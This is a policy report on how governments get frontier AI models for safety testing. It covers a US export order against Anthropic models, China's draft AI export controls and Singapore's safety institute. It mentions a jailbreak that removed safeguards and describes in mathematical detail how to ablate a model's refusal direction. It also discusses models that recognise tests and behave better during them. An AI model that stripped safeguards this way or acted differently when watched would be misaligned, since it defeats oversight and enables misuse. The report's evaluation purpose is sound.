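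The administration had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If a prompt could fully remove Fable 5's safeguards, every customer would have that ability. A ban limited to China and Russia might not have kept out a foreign intelligence service, which could open an account through a front company in a friendly country. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that, according to an official, the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. That is hard to reconcile with the account of a person close to Anthropic, who told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

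The public evidence does not show that the Amazon technique gave users this full ability. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. If they were right, the order stopped a security team in Seoul from using Fable 5 for work it could still do with a Chinese model.

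Nationality was also a poor test for this danger, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. The dispute ended partly because Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's figures, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and because CAISI tested the old and new safeguards.

### Foreign testers before, during and after the order

The order covered public safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies abroad as well as paying customers. The table follows three of them.

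| Body | Before June 12 | June 12 to 30 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tested Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5's safeguards before launch | Could not use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 under the order's terms | Reported on the behaviour of agents running Mythos 5, but did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Had an invitation to join Glasswing | Lost the offer of access | Began testing Mythos 5 in September, without Mythos 5.1 |
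| KISA, South Korea's internet security agency | Had just joined Glasswing but had not put the model to practical use | Lost access to Mythos 5 | Depended, as of June 30, on Anthropic's talks with Washington about foreign members |

*South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 institutions in 15 countries to Glasswing on June 2, including KISA. KISA had access for about ten days.

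Lutnick's order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, so Anthropic still had some choice about who could use the older model. The American companies Cisco and Dragos confirmed that they still had access to it, while Anthropic told ENISA that the agency would get none. TNW's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it was deciding. A foreign agency therefore has to persuade both a company and a government, and may not know which of them refused.

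South Korea's science ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic while the ban was in force. Under it, the country's AI Safety Institute and the company agreed to cooperate on evaluating models and autonomous agents (Digital Today, *Science Ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security*, 2026). *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the institute's head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said after a July meeting in Seoul that the restrictions had unsettled national safety institutes. He said delegates wanted earlier access to relevant American government information before Washington acted this way again. He was also concerned that tighter American and Chinese controls could put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

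Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations did get it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. No export order was in force at the time. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from UK AISI before launch, and Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision.

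British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy institute in London, expects more such cases because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. However, the Cabinet Office told ITPro that UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). One missed model and one tested model are too few to establish a policy, but they show that even Britain's access depends on each developer's decision about each release. A hedging state would be unwise to plan on better treatment than Britain gets.

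### Terms on which a foreign government can test

The easiest way to get access to Fable 5 is to buy the public service, but its filters complicate the results. When they block a request, Anthropic sends it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. If a tester gives Fable 5 a hundred hacking tasks and ignores those notices, the final score will partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days and monitors it for misuse, so a government that sends secret test questions leaves a copy with the company. A tester who tries jailbreaks will closely resemble an attacker in that monitoring and should get written permission first. Anthropic runs a programme that reviews jailbreaks submitted by researchers, but a government that plans to publish its results should settle the terms of publication with Anthropic separately.

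In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would refuse service to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions such as China. The rule would exclude a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur that a Chinese company mostly owns, but not an institute that belongs to the Malaysian state. This restricts whom a hedging state can hire to compare American and Chinese models.

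Vetted programmes such as Glasswing offer a version with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Glasswing exists to help its members defend their systems, so a national cybersecurity agency fits better than an institute that wants to publish a comparison with Kimi. A state could apply through its cybersecurity agency but should ask whether the terms let the agency share results with the rest of the government.

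Pre-release access usually comes through a voluntary agreement. South Korea and Singapore each have one with Anthropic. A general promise to cooperate on evaluations does not specify the most useful details, including which models the institute will get, how many days before launch it will get them, and which safeguards will be turned off.

### What the American government gets

CAISI's arrangements are also voluntary, but they cover more. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. All five allow joint research and tests before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the American government more early access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work beside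 government testers, and a significant allocation of computing power. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its threat reports before publishing them.

CAISI also belongs to the same department as BIS, the bureau that issues export licences, an advantage that no agreement could give a foreign institute. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the President's voluntary process. UK AISI has no comparable power behind it if a developer turns it down.

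President Trump set up that process in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the order expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Commerce weakened that assurance ten days later by using export controls to impose the ban.

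Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) cited reports that the framework covers only closed models, which developers should submit when they are nearly ready for launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that during the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access.

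A foreign institute that has to wait for the American review to end may have only a few days with the model before launch. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed as an open question whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that it does not always prevent such sharing in practice.

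### What a contract could secure

A hedging state can still negotiate better terms than an ordinary customer gets. Some of those terms would have remained in effect under the June order, but no contract can oblige an American company to break American law.

| Clause | What the tester gains | Effect of an order like the one in June |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to finish tests before access ends or the model changes | The order overrides it, since Anthropic itself had about 90 minutes |
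| Continuity for testers | Access for named staff when ordinary customers lose theirs | The order overrides it unless Washington grants a licence or an exemption |
| A fixed version | The same model, filters and settings throughout the test | The order overrides it while access is off, but the promise applies again afterwards |
| The right to publish | Freedom to release unfavourable results without the developer's approval | The clause survives for results that the tester already holds |
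| Complete records | The tester's own copy of every prompt, reply and version name | The clause survives if the tester saves the copies as it goes |
| A duty to seek a licence | A prompt application by the developer that names the tester | The clause survives, but Washington can refuse the application |

The clause on a fixed version matters even when access isn't interrupted. Fable 5 kept its name when it came back on July 1, but its new filter blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one. A tester who compared its refusals on June 10 with those on July 2 could easily have mistaken the new filter for a change in the model. The contract should therefore require a new version name whenever the developer changes the filters. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to record when access stopped and which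 model they used instead, and testers need the same records.

Developers will probably resist an unlimited right to publish, because a report that explains a working jailbreak helps attackers. Letting testers publish after a fixed period for repairs would meet that concern without giving developers a veto.

Only the US government can promise that access will continue. The exemption of June 26 shows that the Commerce Department can name organisations that keep their access, so a government could ask for its testing institute to be put on such a list before the next dispute. In August, five senators asked the administration how it would avoid disrupting access for "allied and partner-nation users", in a letter that Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026) published. Britain can plausibly claim to be an ally or partner, but this would be harder for Kazakhstan, which has ties to both blocs.

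The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push foreign governments towards Chinese models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said during the ban that it is "never a good idea to have one option". For a tester, a second option means keeping an open-weight model on its own machines and having already run the same tests on both that model and the American one. The tester could then continue part of its work during an interruption, but it could not learn anything new about the American model.

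American policy has since made that backup harder to build. On November 19, 2026, BIS introduced a rule requiring licences for advanced computing chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It does not regulate access to models, but a testing institute in Kuala Lumpur that wants new American chips to run Kimi's weights now needs a licence from BIS, the bureau that cut off foreign access to Fable 5.

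## Chinese open weights and Beijing's proposed export controls

A tester with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines can keep working during an American cut-off like the one in June. That protection lasts only as long as Chinese companies publish weights and Beijing lets them. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including its largest models. The draft is lenient towards weights that anyone can download, but it would give the Commerce Ministry a say over releases that companies have decided for themselves until now.

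### What a tester can do with a downloaded model

Testers benefit most from being free to modify the weights, but even an unmodified copy solves some of the problems that testers had with Fable 5.

Anthropic changed Fable 5's filter without changing the model's name, whereas a downloaded file changes only if its holder changes it. Testers can confirm that a file is unchanged by computing its checksum, a short string that will be different if the file differs at all. If institutes in Jakarta and Astana get the same checksum for Kimi K3, they have the same weights. They also need to exchange their software settings, which the checksum does not cover. Such settings ruined the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3.

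An institute can also keep its tests private, but only if it runs the open weights on machines it owns or rents from a company it trusts. Developers then can't train their next models on its questions about, for example, flaws in a national power grid. An agent that searches the web during a test still leaks its queries.

With the weights, a tester can measure what the model is able to do once it stops refusing. The usual way is to fine-tune it on examples of compliant answers. A cheaper method edits the model's internal signals. As the model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The tester runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and averages the activations at one layer for each set. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction in which the activations shift when the model is about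 to refuse. Let u be that direction, scaled to length one. The tester then replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − (x · u)u,

which removes the part of x that lies along u and leaves the rest alone. In many open models, this stops most refusals without any further training. It can also damage the model, so a careful tester runs an ordinary benchmark before and after. If the model has become ten points worse at repairing software, a low score on dangerous tasks may reflect the damage. CAISI's published tests of Chinese models left out this step, so another institute could add something new by taking it.

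Activations also help testers deal with models that may recognise a test and behave better during it. A tester can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the model is treating a prompt as a test, and then compare its behaviour in the two cases. Testers usually save activations from only a few layers because recording all of them is impractical. A model with 60 layers that each pass on 7,000 two-byte numbers produces 840 kilobytes of activations per token, or 840 gigabytes per million tokens. Finding a trigger that someone has deliberately hidden is much harder, even with the weights.

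### What the download leaves out

Developers rarely share their training data and code, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes. Without the data, a tester cannot easily tell whether a model solved a public benchmark or memorized its answers. The tester also cannot trace a wrong answer about pension rules to its source, which might be an outdated website or a gap in the Kazakh-language training text.

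The developer's own risk findings are also missing unless it publishes them. Suppose a company's staff found that an early version gave useful help with a biological weapon, and then trained the final version to refuse. An outside tester who knew this would know where to look, because fine-tuning might bring the ability back. A tester with only the weights has to think of that possibility and pay for the experiment.

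### The machines needed for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as Moonshot's earlier Kimi models. Storing the weights takes 1.4 terabytes of memory at 4 bits each, or 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits. A common type of accelerator, a chip built for AI work, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 10 accelerators at 4 bits or 20 at 8 bits.

| Model | Weights | At 4 bits | At 8 bits |
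|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes, 10 accelerators | 2.8 terabytes, 20 accelerators |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.8 terabytes, 6 accelerators | 1.6 terabytes, 12 accelerators |

These are minimums, because the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and long agent tests use a lot of it. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight. Kimi K3 would fit on two servers at 4 bits, with about 850 gigabytes to spare, and would need three at 8 bits. Large Chinese models typically use only a small part of their weights for each token, which reduces computing time but not memory, because the next token may require any of the weights.

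Developers often keep some parts of a "4-bit" model at higher precision, which makes its files larger than the number of weights suggests. Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion weights, which would take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, but the download was 594 gigabytes. If Kimi K3 had the same proportions, it would take up nearly 1.7 terabytes and need twelve accelerators. Testers should therefore use the size of the published files to estimate the hardware they need.

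Renting makes this affordable. At an assumed price of $4 per accelerator per hour, two servers cost $64 an hour. A hacking test that ran for 74 hours, as the Japanese institute's did with GLM-5.3, would cost about $4,700. Full fine-tuning needs far more hardware because the standard method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every weight it trains. For Kimi K3, that comes to 45 terabytes, or 318 accelerators. Most testers would instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, which needs little more hardware than running the model.

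In *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, argues that training a top model can take tens of thousands of accelerators but testing one for safety takes far fewer. Open weights therefore let many more research institutes and governments test models and reproduce safety problems. The comparison is right, and it gives a hedging state a good reason to value Chinese weights. But some ministries cannot obtain even sixteen accelerators, and staff who can use them well may be harder to find than the chips.

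### What the licences allow

DeepSeek published V4 Pro under the MIT licence, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). The licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, share and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. It does not exclude any nationality or purpose, and it has no clause that lets DeepSeek end it. An institute may therefore alter V4 Pro, test it, publish the results and send the altered copy to another institute.

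In 2025 Moonshot attached one further condition to Kimi K2, requiring any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. That would not hinder a testing institute, but it might affect a national telephone company that built a chatbot on the model. Licences apply to particular releases, so a government that wants to use Kimi K3 should check the terms that came with K3 and keep a copy with the weights.

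A licence gives the company's permission. Whether the company may publish its next model at all is a question for the Chinese state.

### From closed meetings to a draft

Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's AI models in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Commerce Ministry led the talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

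Reuters reported the talks on July 7. According to a summary by RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, they covered export restrictions or licences for advanced models, potentially both open and closed. Officials also considered making it a national security offence to steal or leak a Chinese company's AI technology. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a more specific idea of limiting foreign downloads of weights while still letting overseas customers use the models as a service. Such a limit would have removed nearly everything described above.

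In the October draft, Announcement No. 48, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, but they can apply for a licence to export restricted ones.

According to 荣, a large model would be restricted if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's top ten in ability. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token of training text for each weight in use. A model that uses 50 billion of its weights at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Such a model would be restricted only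 if it met the size or ranking condition.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 are over the size limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro is under it, but 荣 counts it among the world's top ten, so a company cannot avoid the controls just by building a smaller model. A ranking is an awkward legal test because a model's position depends on the benchmark and can change when a competitor releases a new model.

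A model's training data can also bring it under the controls, whatever its size. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", two categories in Chinese data security law. Foreign testers seldom see the training data, so they have little chance of predicting which models these provisions would cover.

The proposed controls would restrict some agent technologies, including planning software that reliably breaks a task into 20 or more steps and software that chooses correctly among 200 or more tools. A Chinese company might therefore be free to publish a model's weights but need a licence to give a foreign institute the unpublished agent software that the model works best with.

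### Exporting a model and offering it as a service

In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the Commerce Ministry treats restricted technology as exported when it moves from China to another country. The ministry counts installing a model on a server in Jakarta as exporting it, but not letting someone in Jakarta send the model questions and receive replies, because the weights stay where they are.

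| Arrangement | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use a restricted model through a programming interface, website or app | Outside the controls |
| A company puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Anyone uses weights that a company has already published | Outside the controls |
| A company publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence |
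| A company runs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar relief |
| A company installs an unpublished restricted model on a foreign ministry's servers | Ordinary licence, unless another exception applies |
| A company exports a model trained on "core data" | Prohibited |

The ministry promises to issue automatic licences almost immediately. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that past open releases are exempt and that future ones can get automatic licences. A government that already holds Kimi K3's weights therefore does not need to apply for a licence.

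The ministry did not define a "lightweight" version, so it is unclear when a compressed model on a government department's own machine counts as a deployment abroad rather than a device. It also did not explain whether a general model that is good at hacking would count as technology for writing malicious code, which the draft prohibits, or for finding software flaws, which it restricts. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) pointed to the timing, since GLM-5.3 is strong at this work. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the companies consulted on the draft now mainly want to know whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

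In June, Washington treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. Beijing's draft would instead control transfers of the technology and leave hosted use unrestricted. A country that uses both countries' models could therefore suddenly lose access to American models while keeping access to Chinese ones, but the next Chinese model might be available only as a hosted service.

### Registration, and the rules in December 2026

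Comments on the draft closed on November 15, and there was no sign of a final version by early December, so the thresholds and licences are still proposals. But registration has been compulsory since October 16 and will remain so until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must tell the Commerce Ministry who will receive it, in which country, for what use and at what expected price. This requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies must also register exports that they had begun but not finished by October 16.

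On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) pointed out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration was not permission to start operating abroad.

The two registrations show that a company could publish weights within days of the new rule. They suggest that the ministry expects companies to register open releases, even though the form seems better suited to a contract with a named buyer than to a public download. They are poor evidence of what happens when the ministry objects to a release, because registration only collects information and the news came from an account close to the state.

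### Whether the best weights will stay open

In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading too much into the remark, because Xi's next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable, and Chinese law routinely gives equal weight to development and security. Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

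In July, officials discussed limiting foreign downloads, but their October draft leans somewhat towards openness, proposing automatic licences for open releases. Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to keep publishing, since free weights attract users abroad who might otherwise pay an American company. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after registration had begun.

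There are also reasons to expect Beijing to keep the strongest models in China. In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026), policy analysts warned that the rules might soon change as models such as GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that the July talks covered unreleased models and that Beijing worries about cyberattacks with systems like Mythos. Open weights make such attacks harder to prevent, because nobody can recall the weights or monitor their use. The ministry has also said that it will keep adjusting the catalogue. It presented this as a way to remove outdated technology, but it could use the same power to withdraw the automatic licence from a category of models.

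The autumn's releases are weaker evidence of continued openness than they look, because a company that expects tighter rules has a reason to publish early. Companies can also choose to keep their models closed, as Baidu did with ERNIE 5.0 before the draft appeared and Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max in November. The most likely outcome is probably that Chinese companies keep publishing strong general models but offer their best ones, especially those best at hacking, only as a service. Gradient Flow similarly concluded in July that open Chinese models would not disappear, but that nobody should assume every future release would be open.

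### Testing with hosted access alone

UK AISI and CAISI had a taste of this in July, when the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited their hacking tests.

A smaller institute would lose more. It would have to trust the developer that the model had not changed between two tests, and its secret questions would pass through a Chinese company's computers. It could not remove the model's refusals or examine its activations unless the company agreed, and the company could close the institute's account. Foreigners already test American models under these conditions.

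Old weights would remain useful for training staff and checking software, but they would soon become a poor guide to the newest models. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, so an institute with only the older model would have badly underestimated what Z.ai's models could do.

A government can prepare by downloading each important release as soon as it appears and recording its checksum, licence and recommended settings. The draft would still allow some access to unpublished models. Joint research that uses resources outside China would qualify for an automatic licence, as would work on international standards. The ministry also promises extra help with technology exports for cooperation among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026. That may favour members such as Kazakhstan over non-members.

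If the final rules keep the current registration questions, these routes won't suit a government that wants to test quietly, because Beijing will learn which foreign institute wants the model and what it plans to do with it before testing begins.

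## Singapore: agreements, institute and test record

Singapore uses American and Chinese models in public projects, has had an AI safety institute since 2024 and signed agreements with four American companies in 2026. Few other countries that use both have as much money or as many contacts for testing. But Singapore's institute has mostly tested how models handle different languages, cultural stereotypes and private data. None of its main reports compares named American and Chinese frontier models.

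### American tools and a Chinese base model

*Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* (Koh, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 officers at GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, use Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. The American order of June 2026 named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so these officers could have kept working with Anthropic's older models, but a broader order would have taken Claude Code away from them.

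Singapore's clearest link to Chinese AI is through SEA-LION, a publicly funded family of language models for Southeast Asia. It supports 13 regional languages, including Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, and Singapore's national language-model programme builds on it, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). In November 2025 its developer, AI Singapore, released a version based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B. Press reports described this as a switch from Meta's Llama to Qwen, but AI Singapore has also built versions on Google's Gemma, so it has not tied the project to one supplier.

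Fine-tuning Qwen on regional languages may improve its Thai but leave some of its original behavior unchanged. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points far more often in Chinese than in English. A tester would therefore have to check the Qwen version of SEA-LION separately in each relevant language.

After the June order, Kenneth Tiong, a member of Parliament, asked how the government would secure access to frontier models and how large a lag it could accept. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied on July 7 that frontier models help with specific uses, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these are a small part of demand. It said capable models were already available for most other work. The ministry expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access and planned to maintain a range of models through several providers,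 but it did not say how large a lag it could accept.

That answer is sensible for an office that summarises documents but less convincing for a testing institute, because hacking tests matter most on the newest models and cybersecurity is one of the ministry's exceptions.

### A university centre and a government authority

Two organisations share the work of the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, is the designated institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sets policy, deals with foreign institutes and helps direct the technical work, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. IMDA is also responsible for developing Singapore's digital economy, so the senior partner both promotes AI and helps test it.

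The centre has a grant of S$50 million, which covers five years from October 2022, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*. That averages S$10 million a year, or about US$7.8 million. The grant also funds research grants, trials with companies and the training of researchers. Even if the institute received all of it, the yearly average would be roughly a tenth of UK AISI's budget. Neither organisation's account gives a separate budget or headcount for the institute, and IMDA may also contribute staff and money.

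The institute's main tool is Project Moonshot, open-source software that runs sets of test prompts on a model and helps people probe it by hand. Anyone can download it, so another country could repeat a test if it had the same prompts, model version and settings.

IMDA has put more effort into helping companies test the products they deploy. In 2025 it started a pilot that paired testing firms with businesses using generative AI. In October 2026 it released a starter kit for testing agents, which covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). It also announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). If accredited firms took over the routine testing of chatbots and office assistants, the institute could spend more time on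 frontier models.

### The models in its published tests

The institute's early reports named the models, but its later ones mostly do not.

| Report | Models | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming challenge, February 2025 | Aya, Claude, Llama, SEA-LION | Cultural stereotypes in Asian languages and English |
| Joint language test, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Whether safeguards hold in ten languages |
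| Joint agent test, January 2026 | Two unnamed models | Data leaks and fraud |
| Test with South Korea, June 2026 | Three unnamed models | Data leaks in routine office work |
| Red-teaming challenge, 2026 | Generative AI apps, unnamed in the institute's summary | Data leaks in English and regional languages |

Claude, Llama and Gemma are American, Aya is Canadian, Mistral Large is French and SEA-LION is Singaporean. None of them is Chinese. AI Singapore later released a version of SEA-LION based on Qwen, a Chinese model, but that was a year after the first challenge, which took place in November 2024.

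MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) describes that challenge. More than 50 people from nine countries used English and their own languages to try to get biased answers from the four models. This kind of red-teaming is good at finding failures that a fixed list of questions would miss, such as an insult that only a local speaker would notice, but it is a poor way to rank models because a model's score depends partly on who attacked it and how hard they tried.

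The 2026 challenge drew participants from 14 countries. A summary published alongside the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports inconsistent security behaviour and weak protection in languages other than English. The institute has also translated safety benchmarks with Japan and worked with Canada to study whether models that grade other models' answers do so consistently across languages.

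Singapore led the joint language test, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) names the two models tested. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Singapore built the tools and ran the platform, so Kenya, a participant, had no recorded right to choose the models or repeat the evaluation.

Singapore came closest to testing dangerous capabilities in the joint agent test, which included a hacking strand. UK AISI led that strand, and Singapore led the one on leaks and fraud (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). The fraud tasks mainly measured safeguards. An agent passed a malicious task if it refused outright, and all its tools were simulated, so a failure shows that the agent was willing to help with fraud but is little evidence of how well it could do so. None of the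 institute's own tests measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

### A data-leak test run twice

The institute's study with South Korea is its most useful work for a government that wants to deploy agents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12 routine jobs, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. The risk was that an agent would leak a password, a salary or an internal note while doing its job, even though nobody had attacked it.

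Each institute designed six of the 12 jobs, built its own test system and ran every job ten times with each model, for 360 runs per institute and 720 in total. A fourth model played the human user and graded the runs with yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained a particular secret. The researchers checked a tenth of the runs by hand.

They scored correctness and safety separately, because an agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in it. If an agent did not reach the risky step, the grader marked the safety question "not applicable" and left it out of the safety score. One model had 19 percent of its safety questions left out this way on the Korean jobs in Seoul's system, so its safety score of 80 percent covers noticeably less of the test than the other models' scores do.

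The table shows the share of completed runs in which the agent met every correctness and every safety criterion.

| Jobs and test system | Model A (closed) | Model B (closed) | Model C (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's jobs, Singapore's system | 17% | 58% | 23% |
| Singapore's jobs, South Korea's system | 15% | 35% | 27% |
| South Korea's jobs, Singapore's system | 21% | 36% | 19% |
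| South Korea's jobs, South Korea's system | 20% | 32% | 18% |

Most failures were partial, since the agents met between 74 and 94 percent of the individual correctness criteria. But one leaked password is enough to cause harm. In one of Singapore's jobs, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices. Every time models A and C did this job on Singapore's system, they handled the delivery question correctly but broke at least one safety rule.

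The task closest to GovTech's programming work, which came from South Korea, required the agent to move configuration files from a private code repository to a public one without copying the passwords and keys inside them. Models A and B met every correctness criterion, but no model met all the safety criteria in more than 10% of runs. An agency that checked only whether its coding agent had finished the task would have missed these safety failures.

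The two institutes also got quite different results for model B. On Singapore's jobs, it succeeded fully in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in South Korea. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1 percent of the time. Nearly all of the gap came from correctness, because the model was fully safe in all 60 runs on one system and 59 on the other. Both institutes would have picked model B as the safest, but a government that required a 50 percent success rate would have accepted it on Singapore's figures and rejected it on South Korea's.

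The study does not name the models, so a government choosing between Claude and Qwen cannot use these results, and readers cannot tell whether Model C is Chinese. Leaving out the names keeps attention on the method, which was the stated purpose of the earlier joint agent test, and probably makes it easier to work with developers. But outsiders cannot check the scores by testing the same models or find out whether later versions have improved.

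### The agreements of 2026

Singapore signed an agreement with Microsoft on June 12, the day Washington cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reported the signing about five and a half hours before Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic. IMDA and Microsoft agreed to develop ways of testing models together, including across languages, and to share information on good practice. They also planned to explore how Singapore could get access to frontier models for testing.

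Microsoft's own models are not among the leaders, but IMDA explained that Microsoft's cloud service also offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One partner can therefore provide access to several companies' models, though a reseller cannot normally supply a version with the developer's safeguards switched off. Microsoft would also have to obey an American export order.

Singapore's agreement with Anthropic followed on October 14. It covers safety and evaluation, research on the economic effects of AI, and adoption by businesses and the public sector. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two sides plan technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, but that Anthropic attached no funding or staffing figures. Anthropic had worked with Singaporean institutions since 2023, including on a red-teaming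 project in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. It also held an evaluation training session with the institute in the week of the signing.

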